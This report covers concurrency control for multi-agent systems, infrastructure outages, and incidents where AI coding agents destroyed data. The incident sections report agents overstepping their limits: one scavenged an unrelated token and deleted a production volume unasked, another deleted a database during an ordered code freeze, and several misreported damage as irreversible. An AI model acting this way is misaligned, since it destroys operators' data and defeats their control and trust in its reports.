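They also found two easy ways to get a check wrong. One is to read the current state, approve the write and then carry it out as a separate step. When the state changed between the approval and the write, this produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of cases, the same as with no check. The other is to let the model report which version it read, when the harness should record that itself. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, misreported the version number in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

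*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) extends the version check to everything an agent has read. Its program sits between the agents and their shared data, logging the version of each item an agent fetches. It rejects a write if any of those items has since changed, even if the agent is writing to a different item. In one test, four agents designed the parts of a data pipeline, and each part depended on the others. With the check off, 590 of 639 writes relied on outdated data. With it on, none of 638 did, but S-Bus rejected about 15 writes for every 16 that succeeded.

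The 92% rate of outdated writes came mostly from having all four agents write at the same time. Khan did not measure whether those writes made the designs worse. In a separate test of 600 runs, in which each agent wrote its own document, the results were coherent whether the agents had current or outdated information. When all the agents wrote into one shared text, the check raised the share of results with contradictions from 85.6% to 100%, because the retries preserved what each agent had written, including the parts that conflicted.

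Even a complete log of requests doesn't fully show what an agent relied on. In the programming tasks that Khan studied, agents made 73.9% of their references to shared data without a fresh read in the same step, because they were working from what was already in their context. S-Bus covers many of these references by recording earlier reads, but it can't identify which of those reads mattered to the agent's decision.

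### How CoAgent repairs conflicts

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, lets each agent judge whether a change matters to its work. The agent can read a description of the change, decide whether its plan still holds and correct only the affected part. A database has to block or restart a transaction because the transaction has no way to make that judgement. CoAgent is a layer of software between the agents and the cluster, and every tool call goes through it.

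1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order. They still run at the same time, but the final result has to match what they would have produced one after another in that order.
2. Each tool declares what it reads and what it changes. When an agent reads something, CoAgent returns the value that the agent would have seen at its place in the order, as far as it is known by then. An agent sees the changes of those before it but not of those after it.
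3. Writes take effect on the cluster immediately. Before each one, the tool saves what it needs to reverse the change, such as the previous number of copies or the configuration that it is about to replace.
4. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, CoAgent adds a message with the new value to the later agent's context. At its next step, the later agent decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs whatever depended on the old value.
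5. If two agents write to the same object in the wrong order, CoAgent corrects this without asking a model. It reverses the later agent's write, applies the earlier agent's and then restores the later one. If the later write simply replaces the whole value, CoAgent records the earlier one and leaves the cluster as it is.
6. An action that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email or making a payment, has to wait until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

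The fixed order prevents an endless loop. Suppose one agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and another has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each is notified of the other's changes, every write prompts another correction and they never stop. In CoAgent, only the later agent is notified, so it makes one correction and the run ends.

In the canary case, A comes first. When A repairs geo, CoAgent notifies B that the image has changed. B rereads geo, finds that only the canary's image depended on the old value, and replaces that image with one command, keeping the rest of its work. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's write, whereas restarting under the optimistic method took about 29 seconds.

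*Atomix* (2026) describes a system that also works at the level of tool calls and controls when the effect of each call becomes permanent. STRATUS, a research system for cloud repairs, takes the simpler approach of letting only one agent change the cluster at a time.

### What the tests found

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks. Five came from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and the other five from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research test suite in which agents repair faults on a real Kubernetes cluster. The original tasks never competed for the same data, so the researchers wrote a second task to conflict with each one. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model. A trial passed if the final state matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

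| Method | Correct final state | Speed compared with one at a time | Tokens compared with one at a time | Canary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | reference | 1.0× | 1.0× | 50.2 s, correct |
| No coordination | 13% of trials | about 1.5× | about the same | 31.8 s, wrong |
| Locking | far above no coordination | 1.04× | substantially more | 53.1 s, correct |
| Optimistic with retry | far above no coordination | 0.93× | 1.83× | 63.7 s, correct |
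| CoAgent | about 5% below one at a time | 1.4× | 1.15× | 32.8 s, correct |

Locking led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the optimistic method led to 0.95 restarts, so neither saved much time. CoAgent kept most of the speed of the uncoordinated runs. In 5 of its 100 trials, an agent received a message about a change but misjudged how that change affected its task.

The researchers chose all ten pairs to conflict, so the 13% is little evidence of how often agents collide in ordinary use. It does show that conflicting tasks rarely turn out right by luck. The 5% comes from conflicts between only two agents, and the risk would add up over a run with many messages, as it does over the steps of a long task. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better but have not tested this. A misjudged message can also leave the system in the wrong final state despite a report of success,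 as in the original canary case.

CoAgent's guarantee holds only if every change goes through its tools. On a real cluster, changes also come from engineers at the command line, other teams' agents and Kubernetes' own controllers, and CoAgent would send no message about those. The declarations must also be accurate, but a configuration change can set off further changes that its author didn't list.

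Agents usually work through a general command line, which declares nothing about what a command will do. CoAgent therefore adds a second kind of agent, the ToolSmith, which writes tools on request and can read the cluster but not change it. Over 71 AIOpsLab tasks, the ToolSmith built 25 tools. The agent that used them solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a plain command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the list of tools, which pointed the agent towards likely faults, so the comparison does not show whether concurrency control helped.

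Serializability also doesn't resolve conflicting goals. An agent that cuts costs and one that keeps response times low can still undo each other's work, even when they take turns. Lyu and colleagues assume that the tasks make sense together in any order, which somebody has to ensure before the agents start.

### Coordination failures and concurrency failures

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many failures researchers attribute to poor coordination are really concurrency failures. In one example, an agent announces a plan, a second agent sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. The third agent acted on a stale read, which looks like a communication problem even though every message was clear and correct. The paper limits its claim to systems in which agents read or change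 shared data during long reasoning steps.

The example is convincing, but their figures don't show how common such failures are. They attribute all of MAST's misalignment group (36.9% of failures) to stale reads and inconsistent state. Cemri and colleagues did not label their traces for concurrency, and failures in that group, such as withholding information, can happen even when agents strictly take turns. The true share could also be higher than 36.9%, because a stale read could be given another label, such as an incorrect check.

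Lyu and colleagues make a similar leap when they write that MAST's misalignment group includes agents that act on the same resource without knowing of each other. Khan, by contrast, argues in his paper on detecting concurrency anomalies that such taxonomies largely lack concurrency failures because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared data. In *S-Bus*, however, he credits MAST with finding that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in one agent framework, although MAST has no failure mode of that name.

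Experiments that change how agents share their work provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues cite results from CAID, which gives each coding agent its own copy of the code and checks the copies when it merges them. CAID scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% when the agents shared one copy and 57.2% for a single agent. Sharing a workspace cancelled out the benefit of extra agents, and separate copies restored it. Part of the gain may come from the check at the merge. Operators also can't copy a live cluster and merge it back the way programmers do with code.

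A team can test whether overlapping work caused a failure by rerunning the agents from the same starting point, one after the other, in both orders. If the failure keeps coming back, overlapping work was probably not the cause. Model outputs vary from run to run, so each order needs several attempts.

Yang and colleagues also argue that better models will not remove the need for special mechanisms, because the probability of a conflict approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. The waiting time supports their argument, since a better model that thinks for longer gives its readings more time to go out of date. But CoAgent depends on the model's judgement, so model quality still matters once the agent knows about a conflict.

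Nobody has yet measured how often such conflicts occur among agents in production. Khan describes the search for records of them as an open research question. In his experiments, stale reads affected 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions in three kinds of task, but he designed the 1% and 100% tasks to produce very low and very high rates.

### Two outages in conventional automation

The best-documented failure of this kind on live infrastructure was an Amazon outage that involved no language models. At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs became unable to connect to DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to a conflict between two copies of the same automation.

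The automation maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists the servers that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the work continues if one fails.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It then started to update the addresses but ran into unusually long delays.
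2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of these quickly and started a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
3. The delayed Enactor, still relying on its first check, wrote its old plan over the new one for DynamoDB's main address.
4. The clean-up found that plan, recognised it as very old and deleted it. The main address now led nowhere.

The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. They identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 AM.

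Other services took much longer to recover. Amazon's system for starting virtual machines depends on DynamoDB and had lost its registrations with many physical servers. It tried to renew them all at once, which took so long that registrations timed out before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but new virtual machines did not start and connect normally again until 1:50 PM.

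As in the canary case, the outage would not have happened if the agents had run one after the other. If the delayed Enactor had finished before the second one started, the second would have replaced the old plan with the new one. In the opposite order, the delayed Enactor's check would have rejected the old plan. The address was left empty because their runs overlapped. The Enactors used a transaction for each update, but they checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and not again when writing. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in checks that run as a separate step.

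*When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), a SiliconANGLE opinion piece by Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at the network company Cisco, presents this outage as a preview of what AI agents will do. In Vaccaro's hypothetical example, three agents respond to a slow database. One adds capacity, another removes it to save money, and a third sends more traffic to the database, which goes down within two minutes. Cisco has an interest in selling tools that monitor such interactions. The Amazon outage is also an imperfect example of parts that each act correctly, because each Enactor followed its instructions but AWS itself describes the cause as a latent defect in the design.

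Vaccaro also includes Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, which fits the pattern only loosely. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. At 11:05 UTC, its engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see more of the tables they could already access. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the change worked as intended. However, an older query, which produced a settings file for the company's bot detection, had been written on the assumption that only one set of tables would be visible. It now returned duplicate entries, and the file doubled in size. Automation sent the file to every machine in the network. The traffic software on those machines normally used about 60 entries and crashed when the file exceeded its limit of 200.

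The system produced a new file every five minutes. Engineers were introducing the change gradually, so for a while the file was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query. The network recovered and failed again several times, and the team at first suspected an attack. Engineers stopped the automatic updates and restored an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

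Locks or retries would not have prevented the outage, because no two programs were competing to write the same data and the order of events hardly mattered. Even if the permissions change had finished before the query started, the next file would have been too large. Cloudflare's remedies include more switches to turn features off across the whole network, and checks on its own configuration files as strict as those for files from users.

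## How one wrong command becomes an outage or lost data

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working alone on a routine task in the staging environment. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, both published detailed accounts.

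### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The company's founder gave his version on the social network X the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the deletion happened like this:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging, which means that some key or password was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a service's data on Railway.
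2. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. It went looking and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the ID of the volume.
4. Railway accepted the token, which was valid for the whole account, and deleted the volume at once. It held the production database.
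5. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest copy that PocketOS could still find was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The guess is a plausible cause, but a model asked to explain a past decision generates a likely account from the text in its context, and that account may differ from how it made the decision. It is easier to confirm that the agent didn't check, because any check would appear in the trace as a tool call.

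Crane describes a staging task and a token that the agent found by itself, but some later reports describe the task differently. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, for example, writes that the developer gave the model access to the production environment. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that the agent found the token, which it says was on the user's machine.

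### What PocketOS got back

Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when he believed that three months of data were gone. PocketOS was running on the old copy. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

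Railway then recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing this, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own. The damage was therefore a long disruption and a lot of manual work. Abdelwahab does not explain how PocketOS combined the recovered database with the bookings it had entered into the old copy in the meantime.

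Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes, counted from when they made contact about the recovery. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. A usable copy existed the whole time, but the customer didn't know about it.

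The two sides also describe the ordinary backups differently. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that the backups were stored in the same place as the data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion also affected the backup records, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. In both accounts, the command that deleted the data also cut off PocketOS's access to its backups.

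Railway's recovery help doesn't cover every deletion. In a forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same help after a command deleted a group of tables in a database. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because Railway has safeguards against volume deletion. A command inside the database changes only the volume's contents, so nothing looks wrong at the disk level.

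### How far one credential reaches

The blast radius of a command or credential is everything it can affect if misused. The command that hit PocketOS affected one volume, its backups and every business that relied on them. The token had a far larger blast radius because it covered every project in the account.

Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that a token can be limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but he admits that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Apart from a login system for outside apps, he lists no token that can change domains but not delete volumes, so Crane seems to be right about operations. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, but one limited to production, where PocketOS presumably needed its domains, might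 not have.

An agent can search thousands of files in a few minutes and try any forgotten token it finds, so its real permissions include those of every credential it can read. This matters even more when several agents share a machine. A team may give one agent read-only rights and another the right to delete, but if the first can open the settings file that holds the second's credentials, it can delete too.

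An agent can also confuse staging with production, even when it has exactly the credentials it should. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The database was hosted on Supabase, and backups saved only part of the data. The article's tags mention migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, and Prisma, a tool for making them. Such tools often include a command that deletes every table and recreates the structure without the data. Programmers routinely use it on test databases. The command looks the same on production, and the only difference may be an address in a settings file, as with `kubectl`.

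In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, reported that a coding agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent was provided by Replit, a platform that also hosts the applications it writes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from production ones. Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it was only text in the agent's prompt, and the database still accepted the agent's commands.

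### How automation completes the damage

After someone requests a deletion, other programs carry it out, and they are designed to complete it thoroughly. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, a post by Abdelwahab from before the incident, describes what happens when someone deletes a volume from the dashboard. The user must be an administrator and pass a second login check if one is set up. Railway schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators, who can cancel it. If no one does, a sequence of programs disconnects the services that use the volume, destroys the disk with everything stored under it, and cleans up the records.

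The agent sent its request through an old API route that defeated both of PocketOS's apparent protections. The request ran without the 48-hour delay and made the backups disappear from view. A second safeguard adds little if it fails for the same reason as the first, as with two reviewers that miss the same errors.

Kubernetes can complete a deletion in a similar way. A record called a claim links a database on the cluster to its disk. If an agent deletes the claim and no pod is still using it, the cluster may delete the disk too, which is the default for disks it created automatically. A controller may then detect that the database is missing and restart it on a new, empty disk. The cluster now has the one running database that the declared state requires, so the controller makes no further corrections.

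Replicas, which are live copies that receive every change, don't help either. They protect against a broken machine, but they repeat a deletion, usually within seconds. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a case without any agents, in which Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, including copies in more than one region. The fund recovered because it also kept a backup with another company.

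Bad settings spread through the same machinery, as the oversized file did at Cloudflare, but they are easier to repair. Once engineers restore the old setting, the control loops distribute it everywhere the bad one went. The loops can't restore deleted data, because the declared state records a disk's size but not its contents.

People rarely have time to step in. A September 2026 TechRadar headline, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, describes an alleged loss on a developer's own computer, in which Claude Code would have deleted about 466 files a second.

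### Which losses can be reversed

One wrong command can cause downtime, lost data, exposed data or runaway costs, but these differ in how much of the damage people can reverse.

| Kind of loss | What people can reverse | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | They can restart the service or restore its settings | The missed hours and the business that customers lost |
| Lost data | They can restore any copy outside the blast radius | Changes made since that copy |
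| Exposed data | They can close the access and replace passwords and keys | Control over copies that outsiders have already made |
| Runaway cost | They can stop the machines or requests | The money, unless the provider waives the bill |

**Downtime** is the easiest outcome to recover from. On 20 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud cut off Railway itself, which took its customers offline too. The Stack reports that service returned after eight hours. The disruption was much wider than at PocketOS, but the systems still existed, so the repair was to restore access to them.

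The amount of **lost data** depends on when the last good copy was made and when somebody notices the mistake. With one backup a day, a deletion at a random moment loses 12 hours of changes on average and 24 at worst. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily copies for six days and weekly copies for 27 days. If an agent corrupts records and nobody notices for a week, every remaining daily copy contains the error, and the team has to restore a weekly one.

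Some lost data can be recreated, but this takes time and work. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again. Sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season.

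The evidence now suggests that an AI agent did not delete the season. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* traces how TV4's account changed. The broadcaster first said that it knew nothing of any AI involvement. Its programme director then blamed a failed backup and denied that an agent had acted independently, which left open whether somebody had used an AI tool. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the investigation found human error and no AI involvement. Outsiders can't verify this because TV4, which commissioned the programme, has kept the details of its investigation private, but the only evidence that an agent was responsible is what unnamed sources told a newspaper.

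**Exposed data** can be impossible to retrieve even when the mistake lasts only minutes. Suppose an agent makes a storage folder public to test a connection, then makes it private again. Anyone who downloaded the files in between still has them. Changing leaked passwords makes the old ones useless, but there is no such fix for leaked medical histories. Messages to outsiders can't be undone either, although a correction can follow. For example, The Insider mentions a report by Anthropic in which Claude sent the police a false tip about a murder case.

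**Runaway cost** grows steadily until someone notices. If an agent rents 100 machines at $4 an hour each on a Friday evening and nobody looks for 60 hours, the bill is $24,000. Stopping the machines takes a minute, but it can lose data if they hold results that nobody has saved elsewhere.

Agents are poor judges of whether damage is permanent. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it could not restore his database, but the platform's rollback function worked when he tried it. The agent at PocketOS called its deletion "irreversible" shortly before Railway reversed it. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in his lecture notes, and it told him it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Claude did suggest restoring them from Dropbox, and that worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering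 pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A user who believes too quickly that data is lost may start rebuilding from scratch, and perhaps overwrite data that was still recoverable.

### Who is to blame

In December 2025 an internal mistake at Amazon interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending. The *Financial Times* linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Reuters, the newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

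Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption was brief, affected only one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless users change the setting. The newspaper had also reported a second outage, a claim Amazon called "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

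*AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that Amazon's reply confirms the core of the story while appearing to deny it. This is partly fair. The two explanations are compatible, because the role made the deletion possible and, if the newspaper is right, the agent chose to do it. Any tool with that role could have deleted the environment, but Amazon doesn't address whether an engineer with the same role would have considered deletion a sensible way to make the change.

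At PocketOS the dispute has four sides.

**The model.** Crane says that the agent broke its rules, and the agent generated a confession to that effect, but the rule it quoted there prohibited only destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. A request to delete a volume is not a git command, though a sensible agent would have applied the rule more broadly. Crane left the model's responsibility for a later post, and noted that he had paid for the best model available. Tom's Hardware found no public reply from Anthropic in the days after the incident.

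**The tool maker.** Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy production systems, but Crane argues that they failed. He also cites an earlier bug, which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged, in a mode meant to restrict agents to reading. Tom's Hardware found no public reply from Cursor either. One weak technical defence is that a filter for dangerous commands would have had to read the contents of the request to recognise a deletion, because the agent used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests.

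Crane's main complaint about Railway is that one request could destroy a production volume without confirmation. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token and an old API route. Abdelwahab adds that the API treated the request like one from any deployment script. Railway nevertheless changed the API, which now delays deletion of volumes and their backups by 48 hours. This delay is probably a better remedy than a confirmation in the API, since an agent can confirm its own request. Crane seems to recognise this, because he asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person.

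The Daily WTF, a site that collects programming mistakes, criticises Railway for issuing all-powerful tokens and its customer PocketOS for keeping one in its code. Crane replies that nothing warned him how much the token could do, and he would never have stored it if he had known. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane now advises other Railway customers to check whether Railway's backups are their only ones.

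Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such cases are "tool failures" and not really failures of the agent. Madden was writing for Prisma, which sells database tools, so the argument also promotes the company's work. It fits part of what happened at PocketOS. A token with narrower permissions, a delayed deletion or a recent backup stored elsewhere would each have prevented most of the harm, even if the agent had made the same mistake. An agent that stopped to ask would have prevented it too, so it is hard to put all the blame on one party.

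The remedies differ in what else they would prevent. Railway's delay also protects against careless people and faulty scripts, but only for deletions made through Railway. A more careful model would make fewer mistakes on every platform, but operators can't know in advance which mistakes it would still make. Operators can set most of the other limits before an agent starts work.

### Why incident counts give no failure rate

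None of these losses is known to have involved several agents working together.

| Case | Agents involved | What happened to the data or service |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | One | Rollback restored the database |
| Kiro, December 2025 | One, according to the *Financial Times* | Service interrupted, then restored |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | One | Railway recovered the database after a long disruption |
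| Supabase, reported July 2026 | One | Backups restored part of the data |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | None, according to TV4 | Editors had to cut the season again |
| Baude's lecture notes, November 2026 | One | Dropbox still had the files |

These cases show what a wrong command can do once an agent has sent it. With several agents, the one that sends the command may not be the one that made the mistake, but the credential and the platform work the same way. The cases don't show whether dividing the work among agents makes such a command more or less likely.

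They also don't show how often agents cause damage. The longest list so far is from a security company. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. To turn this into a rate, one would need the number of times agents ran with the power to do damage, *N*, and the share of damaging runs that became known, *r*:

failure rate = 188 / (*r* × *N*)

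Nobody has published how many such runs agents make or what share of the damaging ones become known. If agents made 10 million runs and every damaging one became known, a count of 188 would mean a rate of about 1 in 53,000. If only 1% became known, the rate would be about 1 in 530. With a billion runs and complete reporting, it would be about 1 in 5.3 million.

Probably only a small share of these incidents becomes public, and that share is certainly unrepresentative. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, helped by the agent's written confession. A company that restores a database from last night's backup has little reason to tell anyone, and Amazon's interruption became public about two months later, when sources told a newspaper. A list based on public reports will therefore contain too many dramatic losses and too few quick recoveries. Cyera also sells software for monitoring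 agents, which gives it a reason to count incidents generously.

Even individual entries can be wrong. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", which is what Crane believed before Railway recovered the database. In its article on Baude, Tom's Hardware still listed the Swedish television edit among things agents had reportedly deleted, weeks after TV4's denial. Anyone who counts incidents from such articles will include a case that probably involved no agent.

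An operator could measure its own loss rate by logging every loss and every run in which an agent was able to change something. It would need many runs, because even after 3,000 without a loss, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That conclusion also assumes that the runs are independent and that future work resembles the past.

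## Why a failed run is hard to reconstruct and repeat

When agents break a live service, the operator has to find out both what is wrong with the cluster and what went wrong among the agents. For example, a checkout service may be down because a clean-up agent deleted its settings after another agent listed them as unused. Restoring the settings ends the outage, but the clean-up agent may delete them again if nobody learns why it deleted them.

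The two investigations interfere with each other. Deleting a faulty pod deletes its local logs, and Kubernetes discards its event messages after an hour by default. Agents that are still running keep changing the evidence, but shutting them down may erase their memory of the run. A sensible order is to withdraw the agents' write access, copy the logs and the agents' state, and then repair the cluster. An operator with customers waiting may reasonably skip the copying, but this leaves less evidence to investigate later.

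### What each record leaves out

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent messages | The tasks, findings and plans that agents sent each other | Whether the findings were true, and what had already dropped out of an agent's context |
| Tool calls with results | Each command, its output and its times | The steps inside a script, output that the harness cut off, and anything that happened after the call returned |
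| Kubernetes audit log | The account, time, type of request and object for each request to the API server | The reason for the request, and the new values unless administrators chose a detailed setting |
| Configuration history | Each version of the files and who saved it | Changes that someone made directly on the cluster |
| Metrics | Load, errors and memory use over time | Who caused a change, and events shorter than the measuring interval |

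Some of these records may not exist. A team that runs its own Kubernetes cluster has no audit log until it sets one up. The configuration history also omits changes made with commands such as `kubectl set image`, which update the cluster but not the configuration files.

### Three agents with one name

Suppose that three agents look after the shop's cluster. One rolls out new versions, one removes unused objects and one responds to alarms. All three use the same service account, `ops-agents`. Shortly after 14:03, new checkout pods fail to start because their settings have disappeared. The audit log contains these entries:

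| Time | Account | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:02 | ops-agents | Update the checkout deployment |
| 14:03:05 | ops-agents | Delete the checkout settings |
| 14:03:09 | ops-agents | List the pods |

The agents' traces show that at 14:03:04 the clean-up agent ran a command that deleted every object labelled "unused", but the harness cut off the list of deleted objects. From 14:02:58 to 14:03:20, the rollout agent was running a script that normally deletes the old settings and creates new ones, but its trace doesn't include the script's individual steps. Either agent could have made the deletion. The log records the network address of each request, but the agents share a machine, so the address doesn't identify which one sent it. The operator therefore can't tell whether to correct the label or the script.

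With a separate account for each agent, the entry for the deletion would name the agent responsible. This protection fails if one agent can read another's credentials. An account name also doesn't identify the run, which matters if the clean-up agent ran forty times that day. For that, the operator needs one trace identifier that goes through every call:

1. The harness creates the identifier when a request or alarm arrives, and every handoff passes it on.
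2. The harness records each model reply and tool call as a span, a timed entry with its own ID and the ID of the step that led to it. The operator can then work back from a command to the reply that requested it and the messages before that.
3. The tool links its span to the cluster's records. The API server gives each audited request an audit ID and usually returns it with the response, so the tool can save the ID in the span.

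The operator can now trace the deletion back to the message that described the settings as unused. The link breaks wherever a program doesn't pass on the identifiers. Kubectl doesn't print the audit ID in its normal output, so the last step is easier with tools that call the API server directly. Controllers usually make their follow-up changes under their own accounts, and the operator has to connect those to the agent's change by hand.

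### Common names for agent records

Agents from different suppliers may record the same facts under different names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools accept, proposes a common vocabulary in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The conventions define operations such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, and fields for the conversation and for an agent's ID, name and version. They also distinguish the model the harness requested from the model that replied, because a provider may serve a particular dated version under a general name.

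A trace can follow these conventions and still be of little use in an investigation. OpenTelemetry requires the agent's ID only where it applies and the conversation ID only where one is available. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires a conversation ID on every span and a name for each agent, which should be unique. Traces include the text of messages only if users switch it on. A default trace could therefore show that the rollout agent called the clean-up agent and how many tokens the call used, but not the content of the request.

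OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of the conventions, lists privacy and data volume among the reasons for letting users turn off text capture. Both reasons apply to infrastructure, where a tool call's result may contain a password. But the operator has to choose before the failure, because the harness can't recover text it didn't save.

OpenTelemetry's vocabulary was still changing in 2026. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software to keep using the old names until users opt in to the new ones. Two agents in the same incident may therefore report the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other.

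OpenTelemetry has moved its generative-AI conventions to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). The move took place in June 2026, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). On 21 August the repository still had no official release, and the conventions had the status "Development", so they may change. Teams can already use them but should save the version number with each trace.

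### Why a rerun may not fail

Programmers often find a bug by making it happen again. This is difficult with agents, even if the operator has the complete prompt.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test of this on Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights. The model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace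 as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends on the size of the batch. A change in other users' traffic can therefore change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Thinking Machines found that the calculation gives identical results as long as the batch is identical, which contradicts the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

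The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order stayed the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 at first and 42 after some improvements. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running models, later added optional modes based on the same idea. These modes help teams that run their own models, but customers of a commercial model depend on what the provider offers. A change of hardware or software version can still change the output.

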